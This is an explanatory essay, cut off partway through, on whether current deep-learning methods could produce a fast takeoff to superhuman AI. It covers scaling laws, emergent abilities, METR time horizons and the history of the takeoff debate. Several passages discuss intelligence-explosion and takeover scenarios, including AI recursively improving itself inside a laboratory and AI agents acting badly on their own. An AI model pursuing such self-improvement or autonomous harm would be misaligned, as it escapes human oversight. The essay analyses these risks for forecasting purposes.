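# Can current deep-learning architectures lead to a fast takeoff, or only to dangerous AI short of superhuman level?

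## What is being asked, and what do the terms mean?

Deep learning is a way of building software by training it instead of writing out its rules. Engineers run data through a network containing a very large set of adjustable numbers, called parameters, and repeatedly adjust them to reduce the network's errors. The best-known AI systems of the 2020s, including chatbots and coding assistants, all come from this method. Some researchers expect it to take AI quickly from roughly human ability to far beyond it. Others expect progress to stall below superhuman level, though AI may do a great deal of damage before then.

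People who argue about this often treat three questions as one: how capable AI will become, how fast it will get there, and how much harm it could do along the way. Answering one doesn't settle the others. AI could stop well short of superhuman ability and still help someone start an epidemic. It could also surpass every human expert slowly enough for laws and institutions to keep up.

### How a current model is made

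Almost every leading model is a transformer, a network design that Google researchers published in 2017, or a close variant. A small program first splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The network turns each token into a list of numbers and passes these lists through a stack of nearly identical layers. In each layer, the "attention" step adds information from earlier positions to each list, so the list for a pronoun can include information about the noun it stands for. A second step then reworks each list separately. After the last layer, the network produces a probability for every token that might come next.

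Pretraining repeats this over trillions of tokens of text and corrects the errors. Suppose the next word in a document is "Paris", and the network gave it a probability of 0.25. The usual penalty is the negative natural logarithm of that probability, here about 1.39. An algorithm called backpropagation calculates whether slightly increasing each parameter would raise or lower the penalty, and the training program moves every parameter a little in the direction that lowers it. If the network gives "Paris" a probability of 0.5 the next time, the penalty falls to 0.69. The network learns geography and grammar without anyone programming them in, because they help it predict text.

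A pretrained model continues documents, so developers train it further to answer questions and complete tasks. They usually train it on sample answers first and then use reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task many times, each attempt is scored, and training makes attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely. Scores can come from people's preferences. In mathematics and programming, they can also come from a computer that checks the proof or runs the code, and researchers call these verifiable rewards. This kind of training taught models to work through many intermediate steps before answering.

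A model can use tools through surrounding software, which carries out commands in the model's output, such as a web search or a few lines of code, and adds the results to the text. The model then continues predicting from that text. When this loop runs for hours, the result is an agent. An agentic system chooses and takes many steps towards a goal by acting on computers or the world. A non-agentic system only answers, predicts or designs, and people do the acting. The same network can be used in either kind of system. Its parameters ordinarily stay fixed after training, however much it reads and does.

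### Superhuman ability, takeoff and jumps

Superhuman AI, or superintelligence, means AI that far exceeds the best people at nearly all intellectual work. A chess program does not meet this standard, and neither would a system that was better at proving theorems than every living mathematician but could not run a small business. AI that falls short of the standard is sub-superhuman, even if it beats people at particular tasks.

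"Human-level" is harder to define. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) is a report for the research organisation RAND that language models largely drafted and researchers checked. It collects eight definitions of artificial general intelligence (AGI), the usual name for AI of about human ability. One requires a system to do most human professions as well as a typical person. A much stricter one requires it to match the best professionals at virtually every cognitive task. Ability is also jagged, meaning that a system can be brilliant in one field and poor in another, so it may reach human level in different fields years apart.

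Takeoff is the passage from roughly human-level to superhuman AI, and a fast takeoff lasts about a year or less. If observers cannot agree to within a year on when AI reached roughly human level, they will also disagree on whether the takeoff was fast.

Speed is also different from smoothness. A discontinuity is a jump well above what the earlier trend predicted. CeSIA's *Takeoff*, a textbook chapter from a French AI-safety centre, treats continuity as a measure of surprise, separate from speed. An invented curve shows why. AI's score starts at 1, and each doubling takes three-quarters as long as the one before. Human level is 16 and superhuman level is 512.

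| Score reached | Months for this doubling | Months since the start |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 12.0 | 12.0 |
| 4 | 9.0 | 21.0 |
| 8 | 6.8 | 27.8 |
| 16 (human level) | 5.1 | 32.8 |
| 32 | 3.8 | 36.6 |
| 64 | 2.8 | 39.5 |
| 128 | 2.1 | 41.6 |
| 256 | 1.6 | 43.2 |
| 512 (superhuman) | 1.2 | 44.4 |

The rise from 16 to 512 takes under twelve months, so this is a fast takeoff, but the curve has no jumps. Someone who noticed the pattern in the first three doublings could have worked out all the others. Even so, continuous progress doesn't guarantee much warning. A yearly survey would record about 2, then 5, then 29, and superhuman AI would already exist by the fourth survey. Progress can also be discontinuous and slow. A score that doubles every five years, with one overnight leap from 20 to 40, still needs some twenty years to get from 16 to 512.

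### Sixty years of argument about takeoff

The idea behind fast takeoff is older than deep learning's success. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, the statistician I. J. Good (1965) imagined a machine that far surpasses any person in every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design a better one, leading to what Good called an "intelligence explosion". In the best-known passage, which the novelist and mathematician Vernor Vinge later quoted in *Technological Singularity*, Good wrote that the machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided that it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Good thought it more probable than not that someone would build one in the twentieth century, which did not happen. He also believed that the designers would first have to understand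 the human brain or human thought better. This has proved largely wrong, since engineers have taken deep learning a long way without that understanding.

In late 2008 the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky debated Good's idea in a long series of blog posts. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) reprints the posts along with a live debate from 2011. Yudkowsky argued that the processes behind past progress had stayed mostly fixed. Evolution built better animals but hardly ever changed how evolution itself works, and people invented science with the same brain design as the first farmers. An AI that understood its own code could improve the system doing the improving, and Yudkowsky expected growth to look quite different after that.

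Hanson answered with the example of Douglas Engelbart, whose team set out in the 1960s to build computer tools that would help it build better tools. By 1968 the team had the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing working. But it did not pull far ahead of the rest of the world, and in the early 1970s it lost most of its funding and dispersed. Hanson argued that useful tools need thousands of small insights from a large community, and that an economy usually grows at a steady exponential rate even when it is full of loops in which one thing speeds up another.

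Hanson and Yudkowsky disagreed mainly about whether a single project could outgrow everybody else put together, and less about speed than their reputations suggest. Hanson took the claim to be that an AI might go from unimportant to world-conquering in about a week. Yudkowsky replied that it might take years to reach the critical point, and that an explosion lasting two years would support his argument just as well. He pictured "a brain in a box in a basement". Hanson gave that a small chance, enough to justify some people spending their careers on it, but didn't think it the most likely future. The basement now looks dated, since Sarma and colleagues put the largest technology companies' yearly spending on AI infrastructure at more than $300 billion. But high costs don't rule out a feedback loop inside one very rich laboratory, which would raise nearly the same worry.

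The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave takeoff speeds their usual names in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. According to AI Impacts, a group that researches the future of AI, he defines a slow takeoff as lasting decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes to days. A threshold of about a year for a fast takeoff is therefore much looser than Bostrom's and includes some takeoffs he would call moderate.

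In a 2018 essay, the AI-safety researcher Paul Christiano defined takeoff speed by economic growth. Takeoff is slow if world output doubles over some complete four-year interval before it first doubles within a single year. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19 per cent a year, compared with roughly 3 per cent recently, so even a "slow" takeoff would be a historic upheaval. Past growth mostly fits Christiano's pattern. AI Impacts found only two occasions on which world output seems to have doubled in some period without first doubling over a period four times as long. Both were before 3000 BC, and output figures for that era can be little more than informed guesses.

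Christiano's main argument is that before anyone has an incredibly capable AI, someone will have a slightly worse one that already transforms the world. The obvious counterexample is the chimpanzee, which is biologically close to humans but has had far less effect on the planet. Christiano replies that AI companies are selecting for usefulness, which evolution never did.

In Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021), Yudkowsky rejected the inference from "nearly the same technology" to "nearly the same impact". AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human Go players, added only a little to earlier techniques and still broke the trend in Go. He also took human evolution to show that a small change in design can open up many fields at once. He expected regulation and habit to keep weaker AI out of the economy. For example, designing a vaccine in an hour instead of a day gains little when approval takes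 months.

The point about approval is a stronger objection to Christiano's measure than to the argument behind it. If ability rises smoothly while paperwork holds output down, the economic test will indicate a fast takeoff even though ability did not jump. Christiano gave a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance, according to Astral Codex Ten's blog post *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*.

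The meanings of "slow" and "fast" takeoff have drifted so far that both terms can describe the same forecast. The researcher Tom Davidson modelled what many people were calling slow takeoff. His model took about three years to go from AI that can do 20 per cent of jobs, weighted by economic value, to AI that can do all of them, and less than another year to reach significantly superhuman systems. Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds* compares this to the face of Mount Everest, which is continuous but too steep to ski. Under a one-year threshold, the final step to superhuman systems counts as fast takeoff.

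### "DL ∩ ASI = ∅"

This leaves open whether deep learning can lead to superhuman AI at all. An anonymous forum post, *For the Record* (2023), flatly denied that it could, about six weeks after the release of ChatGPT. The formula in its full title is set notation for the claim that no system belongs to both deep learning and artificial superintelligence.

The post contains two theses. The weak thesis is that deep learning will not be enough to create a superintelligence. The strong thesis is that the first superintelligence, if anyone builds one, will contain no deep learning at all. The strong thesis would be false if that system used even a few network layers to clean up camera images, but not if it merely ran on chips that deep learning helped to design. The author counts a system as deep learning if it has a very large number of parameters, at least millions, that start out random, sit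 in largely uniform layers and change through a simple algorithm such as backpropagation. Transformers easily meet this test, as would many designs that nobody has thought of yet, and the author means the weak thesis to cover those too.

The theses are more independent than the names "weak" and "strong" suggest. A hybrid that joined a deep network to a very different reasoning system could confirm the weak thesis and refute the strong one. The strong thesis is demanding because it requires that the first superintelligence not use deep learning, the best method of perception now known, in any of its parts. One commenter gave the strong thesis a probability of less than 15 per cent.

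A bigger difficulty is that, to count the prediction as refuted, the author wants feats that would end all debate, such as enclosing a star to capture its energy or releasing nanobots that eat the biosphere. The author concedes that people may not survive to see the matter settled. AI could far exceed the best people at nearly all intellectual work for years without doing anything of the kind, so the prediction could stay formally unrefuted long after superhuman AI, in the ordinary sense, had arrived.

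Two commenters raised questions that the post leaves out. One asked whether a deep-learning system could cause catastrophic damage before anyone reaches superintelligence. The other thought the key question was whether such a system could build a superintelligent successor. If the answer to either question is yes, the weak thesis offers little reassurance, even if it is true.

### Four outcomes

Put height and speed together and there are four outcomes to examine.

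A fast takeoff on current architectures would mean that transformer-based models, trained much as they are now, reach human level and far surpass it within about a year, most plausibly because they have taken over improving AI. Sarma and colleagues note that this could happen inside laboratories before there is any sign of it in the wider economy.

Another possibility is a gradual rise to superhuman AI by the same methods. Each generation of models speeds up research somewhat more than the last, and reaching superhuman level takes years. Sarma and colleagues describe a view on which it could take longer still, with a decade or more between AI that can do all AI research and true superintelligence, because ideas get harder to find or hardware and data run short.

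Progress could also stall below superhuman level, and AI could still do serious harm, either because people misuse it or because AI agents act badly on their own. Leading AI companies already plan for this with safety frameworks that trigger extra precautions when a model shows a particular dangerous ability, whether or not the model is generally intelligent.

The stall could also end when a new architecture takes over. Turing Award winner Yann LeCun argues that models which predict text token by token lack an internal model of the world and cannot plan, and he has proposed a different kind of network to replace them. His design is still deep learning by the forum post's test, so its success would count against the weak thesis even if current architectures had failed.

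These outcomes overlap. During a stall, no one can tell whether a new architecture will end it, and serious harm can occur in any of the four. Higher benchmark scores will be of little help in distinguishing the outcomes because, as Sarma and colleagues point out, both optimists and sceptics about scaling expect them. It would be more informative to test whether larger models still perform well on problems unlike anything in their training.

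## Does scaling make abilities appear suddenly?

Developers have improved language models largely by scaling them, which means using more parameters, data and computing power. If scaling can make an ability appear suddenly, a laboratory could train a far more dangerous model than it expected. If abilities instead grow steadily with scale, developers can predict most of them.

### The scaling law

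The best-known formula comes from the company DeepMind. For *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) trained more than 400 models of different sizes on different amounts of text and fitted one equation to the results:

loss = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

The loss is the average penalty per token when the model predicts text. N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss that would remain with an infinitely large network and unlimited training text, because nobody can predict exactly what a writer will put next. A/N^α is the extra loss from the network's limited size, and B/D^β is the extra loss from the limited training text. A and B scale these two terms, and the exponents α and β set how quickly they shrink as N and D grow.

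The team's fit gave E = 1.69, A = 406, B = 411, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. With these values, each doubling of the parameters cuts the network-size term by about 21 per cent, and each doubling of the text cuts the data term by about 18 per cent. Because the terms shrink, each doubling reduces them by less than the one before. The first row below is Chinchilla, the model the team built to test its formula. Each later row has ten times the parameters and text of the row before, which takes about a hundred times the computing power.

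| Parameters | Training tokens | Predicted loss | Typical probability given to the right token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 1.94 | 14.4% |
| 700 billion | 14 trillion | 1.81 | 16.3% |
| 7 trillion | 140 trillion | 1.75 | 17.3% |
| no limit | no limit | 1.69 | 18.5% |

Later researchers refitted the data and got somewhat different constants, but the curve has the same shape, with no jumps. It covers only pretraining, and it tracks only the average loss over all text. Very few tokens in a training set depend on being able to multiply, for example, so a model could go from hopeless to reliable at multiplication while its average loss barely changed.

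### Emergent abilities and the choice of metric

Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that nobody could have predicted it by extending the smaller models' scores. Arithmetic was one of their examples. Versions of OpenAI's GPT-3 model with fewer than 13 billion parameters got almost no short sums right, but scores rose sharply once models reached that size.

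Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that many of these jumps came from how the answers were scored. On one large collection of tests, more than 92 per cent of the apparent jumps occurred under two scoring rules. One gave credit only if the whole answer matched exactly, and the other only if the model rated the right option above all the others. When Schaeffer and colleagues gave GPT-3 partial credit for sums that were nearly right, its scores rose smoothly with model size. They also made ordinary image-recognition networks appear to gain abilities suddenly by scoring them more harshly.

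A 50-step task shows how this happens if every step must be right, mistakes are independent, and the model never corrects one.

| Accuracy per step | Chance of getting all 50 right | Chance of at least one success in ten tries | Number of steps completed half the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.5% | 5% | 7 |
| 95% | 8% | 55% | 14 |
| 99% | 60% | over 99.9% | 69 |
| 99.9% | 95% | over 99.9% | 693 |

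Raising a model's accuracy on each step from 90 to 99 per cent looks like modest progress, but it can take the model from almost always failing long tasks to usually completing them.

This reply does not explain every jump. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) plots test scores against pretraining loss instead of model size. On several tests of knowledge and mathematics, models did no better than chance until the loss fell below a certain level, and then they improved. The same pattern appeared under scoring rules that give partial credit. Abrupt changes also occur within a single training run. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) reports that, during a short stretch of training, small transformers acquire a circuit for continuing repeated patterns, which leaves a visible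 bump in the loss curve.

So partial credit doesn't explain everything. But a threshold in the loss is less alarming than a jump with no warning, because the loss falls predictably. It is still hard to know where the threshold lies for an ability that no model yet has. In *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024) partly solved this problem. They gave small models extra training on a task, which made the ability appear at a smaller scale, and used the results to predict when larger models would acquire it without the extra training. In the best cases, this worked for models trained with up to four times as much computing power. That is useful but gives limited warning, because developers often scale up by more.

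### Why a measurement effect can still be a real jump

Even if models improve smoothly, as Schaeffer and colleagues' work suggests, the effects can be sudden and harmful, because people often care about whether a model completes the whole task. A program with one fatal error doesn't run, and an intruder who gets through nine of a network's ten defences has stolen nothing. If a model's accuracy per step rises from 95 to 99 per cent, the model may go from a curiosity to a product, or to a weapon, within one release.

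An attacker who can fail with little consequence doesn't need a 60 per cent success rate on each try. At 95 per cent accuracy per step, ten independent tries already give better than even odds of at least one success. The danger therefore grows earlier and more gradually than the single-try score does. If one failure alerts the defenders, however, the single-try score is the relevant measure, and the change is abrupt.

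A yes-or-no count hid a trend in the November 2026 tests by METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models. METR asked models to design new evaluations, and its staff judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). That count shows no progress, but METR rates newer models such as Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" on this work, and models from a year earlier "clearly below the bar". A later rise in the number of useful designs would surprise anyone who had watched only that number.

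### How METR measures a time horizon

METR's main measure is the time horizon, the length of task, in skilled human time, that a model completes half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR pays professionals to do tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and averages the times of those who succeed. A model then attempts each task six times. METR fits a curve to the results, which one can write as:

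chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^k)

Here t is the time a task takes people, h is the model's horizon, and k sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the model has a 50% chance of success. A two-hour horizon therefore describes how hard the tasks are, not how long the model runs. Models usually finish such tasks several times faster than people do.

The table of 50-step tasks suggests why horizons might grow exponentially. Each time a model's error rate per step halves, the number of steps it can complete half the time roughly doubles. But real tasks don't quite fit this pattern. If errors came at a constant rate, the horizon for 80 per cent success would be about a third of the horizon for 50 per cent. Benjamin Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* puts these horizons at one hour and 14 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released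 in February 2026. So something besides length must make tasks hard. METR's results for OpenAI's GPT-5 support this. On tasks close to its horizon, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

In January 2026, METR (2026) enlarged its set of tasks from 170 to 228 and recalculated the trend. The horizon doubled every 196 days over 2019 to 2025, every 131 days counting only models released since 2023, and every 89 days counting only those released since 2024. These rates multiply the horizon by about 3.6, 7 and 17 a year. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's November 2026 update, added longer and more open-ended tasks. According to Newsroom America's summary, the earlier plot showed a doubling about every four months, and some abilities are still growing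 exponentially, though models remain weaker at judgement than at coding.

The growth rate is more reliable than the horizons themselves. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the pseudonymous blogger ErnestScribbler (2026) allowed for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people, and found that no variation of the analysis changed the doubling time by as much as 10 per cent. A systematic error in those human times, however, could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The data are weakest for the longest tasks. Of the 31 tasks in its January set that take eight hours or more, METR had timed people on only 5 and estimated the times for the rest. METR (2026) also warned that the results came to depend more on choices in the analysis as models began to complete nearly everything in the set. Correcting one modelling mistake lowered recent models' horizons by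 up to 20 per cent.

The time people take on a task is also an uneven measure of how hard it is for AI. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026), the statistician William Fithian reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that tasks taking people 2 minutes are hardly easier for AI than tasks taking 30. Raising a model's time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold gains. Many models of 2023 and 2024 had horizons between 3 and 30 minutes, so part of the speed-up since 2024, though probably not all of it, may come from the way horizons are measured. On METR's figures, Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a horizon of 60 minutes in February 2025, and Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 320 minutes nine months later. Both are above the 3-to-30-minute range, and the gap implies a doubling about every 113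 days, still much faster than the 196-day trend.

Even so, time horizons don't measure performance on ordinary work, because METR's tasks are self-contained and a computer can mark them. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared horizons extrapolated from benchmark scores with internal data from OpenAI and Google. At 80 per cent success, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as those OpenAI found on its own work and 41 times as long as Google's. This gap matters a good deal when the trend is used to calibrate a model of an intelligence explosion. It matters less when looking for sudden jumps, which requires a consistent measure more than a realistic one.

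### How Epoch AI combines benchmarks

A single test is a poor instrument for following AI over many years. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks*, point out that a bad model and a terrible one can both score zero, so the test cannot separate them. The same happens at the top once models get everything right. The research organisation Epoch AI deals with this through its Capabilities Index, which joins many tests into one scale using item response theory, a statistical method from educational testing. Each model gets an ability θ. Each test gets a difficulty b and a slope a, which measures how sharply the test separates weak models from strong ones. The expected score is:

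score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

With a slope of 1, a model whose ability matches a test's difficulty scores 50 per cent. A model one unit better scores 73 per cent, and one five units better scores 99 per cent, at which point the test can barely measure further improvement. Because models take overlapping sets of tests, a computer can find the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the scores. A new model can then be placed on the scale without taking every old test.

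Epoch AI fixes its scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, at 130 and GPT-5, from August 2025, at 150. Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, gives OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, from September 2026, a score of 166. Scores therefore rose fairly evenly, by 20 points in about fourteen months and then by 16 in the next thirteen. Small gaps mean little, since Lee puts Claude Fable 5.1 at 164 while Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, put it at 166. A single score also hides differences between fields, as GPT-6 Astra scores 170 on mathematics and 164 on software engineering. Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra have since taken the top places, but Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, found that neither met Epoch AI's standard for an employee.

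### Claude Mythos Preview

The best candidate for a sudden jump is Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced on 7 April 2026, two months after Opus 4.6. Its skill at breaking into computer systems alarmed many people. Until then, Anthropic's models had gained a steady 15 to 16 points a year on the company's own version of the Capabilities Index. The essay *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* estimates from Anthropic's graph that the score rose from about 153 for Opus 4.6 to about 161 for Mythos Preview.

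The figure in the essay's title is probably too high. Anthropic calculated how much its trend steepened under different assumptions about when the change began. The slope was 1.86 times the old one if the change began with Opus 4.5, and 4.28 times if it began with Opus 4.6. At 4.28 times the old rate, two months would produce 8.6 months of progress. But that slope is based on a very short stretch of data, and the eight points on the graph amount to about six months at the old rate. Todd also reads the graph as showing six months of progress in two months, or in three counting to the model's full release.

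Time-horizon estimates should show whether Mythos Preview continued the earlier trend or jumped ahead of it, but they are too imprecise. METR estimated that an early version had a horizon of at least 16 hours, with an interval from 8.5 to 55, and warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable on its tasks. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives an estimate of about 12 hours for Opus 4.6, with an interval from 5.3 to 66, so the two intervals overlap almost completely. If the horizon had kept doubling every 89 days, it would have reached about 19 hours by the time Mythos Preview was announced. Six months of progress would have taken it to about 50 hours. Both figures fall inside the interval for Mythos Preview. The essay's forecast of 87 hours falls outside it, but METR's tasks were too short to rule out such a horizon.

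Todd considers four possible explanations for the apparent jump on Anthropic's index: a fluke, an unusually large training run, general skills that carry over from shorter tasks to longer ones, and AI speeding up Anthropic's research. He finds the first two most plausible. Mythos Preview costs about five times as much to use as its predecessor, which suggests that the model is about five times as large. A company can get gains sooner by training one very large model, but it can't make its models five times larger every two months. But one outside estimate of the computing power used was roughly in line with the industry's long-run trend, so the run may have been unusual only for Anthropic. Anthropic said the gains it could identify came from human research without significant help from AI, but it kept the details secret.

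Benchmark tuning is harder to rule out. According to the online notes *Epoch AI*, Anthropic's index relies mostly on the company's internal tests, and its scores are not directly comparable with the public ones. If Anthropic tends to improve its models on the skills it tests, its index will rise faster than a neutral one. Todd cites a conversion to Epoch AI's scale that puts Mythos Preview on the industry's trend, but as a reader of the essay pointed out, the conversion starts from Anthropic's own data, so it can't reveal tuning. It does suggest that Anthropic had been behind the leaders and caught up, which would make the jump large for the company but small for the field.

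Nine days after announcing Mythos Preview, Anthropic announced Opus 4.7, which returned to the old trend. That fits the idea that Mythos Preview was ahead because it was bigger, and it counts against a sudden speed-up across all of Anthropic's models. But *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) relays METR's finding that Anthropic's progress since October 2025 has been roughly twice as fast as before. In *dprkay's Shortform*, the forum user dprkay (2026) redrew METR's graph of Anthropic's index and found that a jump at Mythos Preview followed by a slope 1.63 times the old one fits quite well. METR rejects a jump alone as the explanation, so the lasting change looks more like a steeper slope than a single jump.

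### What would count as a discontinuity

To count as a discontinuity, a jump has to show up on a graded measure and exceed the usual scatter of models around the trend. A new record isn't enough, since steady progress regularly produces records. A leap on a pass-or-fail test isn't enough either, because smooth improvement can produce one, as in the 50-step example. The size of a jump is naturally measured by how long the old trend would have needed to reach the same level. In its study of past technologies, AI Impacts counted only jumps worth at least ten years of earlier progress, which is a very strict test for a field in which two years is a long time. Even a threshold of one year of progress in a single release would exclude Mythos Preview, which was about four months ahead of the trend.

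A stronger case appeared in September 2026, on a narrower ability, which is how well models do without writing out their reasoning first, as they usually do. Using data up to April 2026, one group had forecast that models' time horizon without written reasoning could pass 7 minutes by 2028 and reach 30 minutes by the end of the decade. The same group's *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* puts GPT-6 Astra at probably 15 to 40 minutes. Few of the tasks were still hard for the model, so the possible range is wide, from 8 minutes to an hour, but even 8 minutes beats the forecast for 2028. This is probably a discontinuity by the one-year standard, although the same model is only slightly ahead of its rivals on Epoch AI's broad index. A change in design or training, rather than scale, could also have produced the result.

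The best-documented break in general progress came in 2024, with the first models trained to reason at length before answering. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted eight kinds of curve to four measures of ability and checked how well each predicted the scores of later models. On three measures, the best fit used separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models, with a one-off jump between them and a slope two to three times as steep for the reasoning models. The fourth measure, a set of unusual machine-learning problems that gives models only five attempts and no outside tools, showed no acceleration. The three measures that showed acceleration lean towards mathematics and programming, where computers can check the answers.

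In that period, developers scaled up reinforcement learning and the computing power models use while answering, but this was a new method. The older recipe of more parameters and more text had produced nothing so abrupt. Ryan Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, observed that several training runs much bigger than GPT-4's had brought no very large jumps. On this evidence, scaling alone has not yet produced a discontinuity in general ability. It has moved models past thresholds on particular tasks, sometimes within a single release, and new training methods have changed the slope of the overall trend.

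Faster growth caused by a new method can be temporary. The essay *METR Time Horizons: Now 10x/Year* argues that companies could expand reinforcement learning very quickly because it began as a small share of their computing budgets. Once it takes up a large share, it can grow only as fast as the budgets do. The essay predicted that the time horizon would return to doubling every seven months sometime in 2026 or 2027, unless another method arrived or AI began to speed up AI research.

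## Can the transformer and its training methods reach superhuman thinking?

AI abilities that have grown steadily can still stop growing. Sublime (2024), in *The AI Race*, argued that deep neural networks have too many built-in limits to become AGI, and that the danger lies in how people use them and fail to regulate them. More specific arguments for such limits concern how much a transformer can compute at once, its training on human text, what reinforcement learning can add, and how much text there is. If any of these sets a hard limit, bigger models won't be enough to reach superhuman thinking.

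### The work a transformer can do per token

A transformer runs through the same number of layers for every token, whether the next word is obvious or depends on a hard calculation. A longer input adds more positions to process in parallel, but no more layers. Merrill and Sabharwal (2023) explain in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* that, because of this fixed depth, a single pass can solve only problems in the class TC⁰. These are the problems that fixed-depth circuits of AND, OR, NOT and majority gates can solve when the number of gates grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's length.

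Suppose a ball is under one of five cups, and someone swaps two cups at a time, then asks where the ball is. A person can follow the ball from swap to swap, but a network that must answer at once would eventually run out of layers if it did the same. It can instead use one layer or group of layers to combine neighbouring swaps in pairs, the next to combine those pairs, and so on, so that 1,000 swaps take ten rounds and a million take twenty. But for any fixed number of layers, this shortcut fails at some length, and no other shortcut works at every length unless TC⁰ equals a larger class called NC¹, which few complexity theorists expect.

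Now let the model write down the ball's position after every swap. Each entry depends only on the previous entry and the next swap, so a few layers are enough however long the game lasts. Researchers call this written working a chain of thought. Merrill and Sabharwal proved that its value depends on its length:

| Steps the model may write, for an input of n tokens | Steps when n = 1,000 | What this allows |
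|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | Only problems in TC⁰ |
| About log n | 10 | Little more |
| About n | 1,000 | Following the ball, or any process with a fixed number of states |
| About n² | 1 million | Deciding whether a route exists on a map of one-way streets |
| Any fixed power of n | Varies | Exactly the problems an ordinary computer solves in polynomial time |

Polynomial time means the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's length. The step counts in the table ignore constant factors, and the claims about what shorter chains can't do depend on unproved but widely accepted conjectures.

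Long chains take time and computing power. Following 1,000 swaps takes 1,000 passes through the whole network. Each new token also attends to all the earlier ones, so a chain ten times as long needs roughly a hundred times as much attention computation. Merrill and Sabharwal doubt that the longest chains would be practical on a large model. Many short attempts can't always replace a long one either. *Let Me Think!* (2025) uses route-finding problems of this kind to show that it can take exponentially many short chains to match one long one.

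These theorems show that suitable parameters exist, not that training will find them. They also describe idealised transformers, and Kolaitis and Sengupta (2026) point out in *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* that small choices in the mathematical model, such as how precisely the network stores numbers, can change the results substantially. But the single-pass limit is a weak argument for a ceiling on AI as people now use it, because leading models write long chains of thought and can use ordinary programs for calculations. Nobody has shown that human reasoning goes beyond polynomial time either.

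### Predicting people and copying them

There is some reason to think that a model trained to predict human writing will end up only about as good as the writers. If a pretrained model is given the record of a chess game between two beginners, the most likely next move is a beginner's move, so the model has to play badly to predict accurately.

But predicting a text can take more skill than writing it, as Yudkowsky argued in a 2023 post, *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*. Suppose a web page lists numbers followed by their prime factors, such as "8,633 = 89 × 97". The author could simply pick two primes and multiply them. The product comes first in the text, though, so the model has to factor it to predict what follows, which becomes extremely hard for large numbers. Similarly, a chemist reporting an experiment only has to write down what happened, while the model has to predict it. A perfect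 predictor of human text would therefore be far better than people at many things. Real models are nowhere near perfect, so the argument shows that learning to predict human text doesn't limit a model to human ability, but not how capable pretraining actually makes it.

A model trained to predict people's choices can outperform those people. For *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained a transformer on chess games between players rated up to 1,000, and it played at about 1,500 when it always chose the move it rated likeliest. If six in ten weak players find the right move and the other four make different mistakes, the most popular move is always right. This only works when the mistakes differ. A model trained on players rated up to 1,500 showed no such gain, and a model would repeat any mistake that most players make.

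Reinforcement learning rewards a system for its results rather than for matching human play. The rules of Go decide who won, so a good move is rewarded even if no person would have played it. DeepMind's first AlphaGo learned from about 160,000 human games before it practised against itself, but its successor, AlphaGo Zero, used no human games. According to Sublime, AlphaGo Zero surpassed both human players and earlier programs after 40 days of playing itself, and some of its moves surprised the best professionals.

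Verifiable rewards do the same for proofs and programs. If a model proves a theorem once in 1,000 tries, then 10,000 tries produce about ten valid proofs, and training can make similar attempts more common. But if its chance of success is practically zero, training has almost no successes to reinforce. It is therefore a serious question whether reinforcement learning can take a model beyond what it could already do.

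### What reinforcement learning adds

In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared how well pretrained "base" models and versions trained further with verifiable rewards solved problems in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. They measured pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts.

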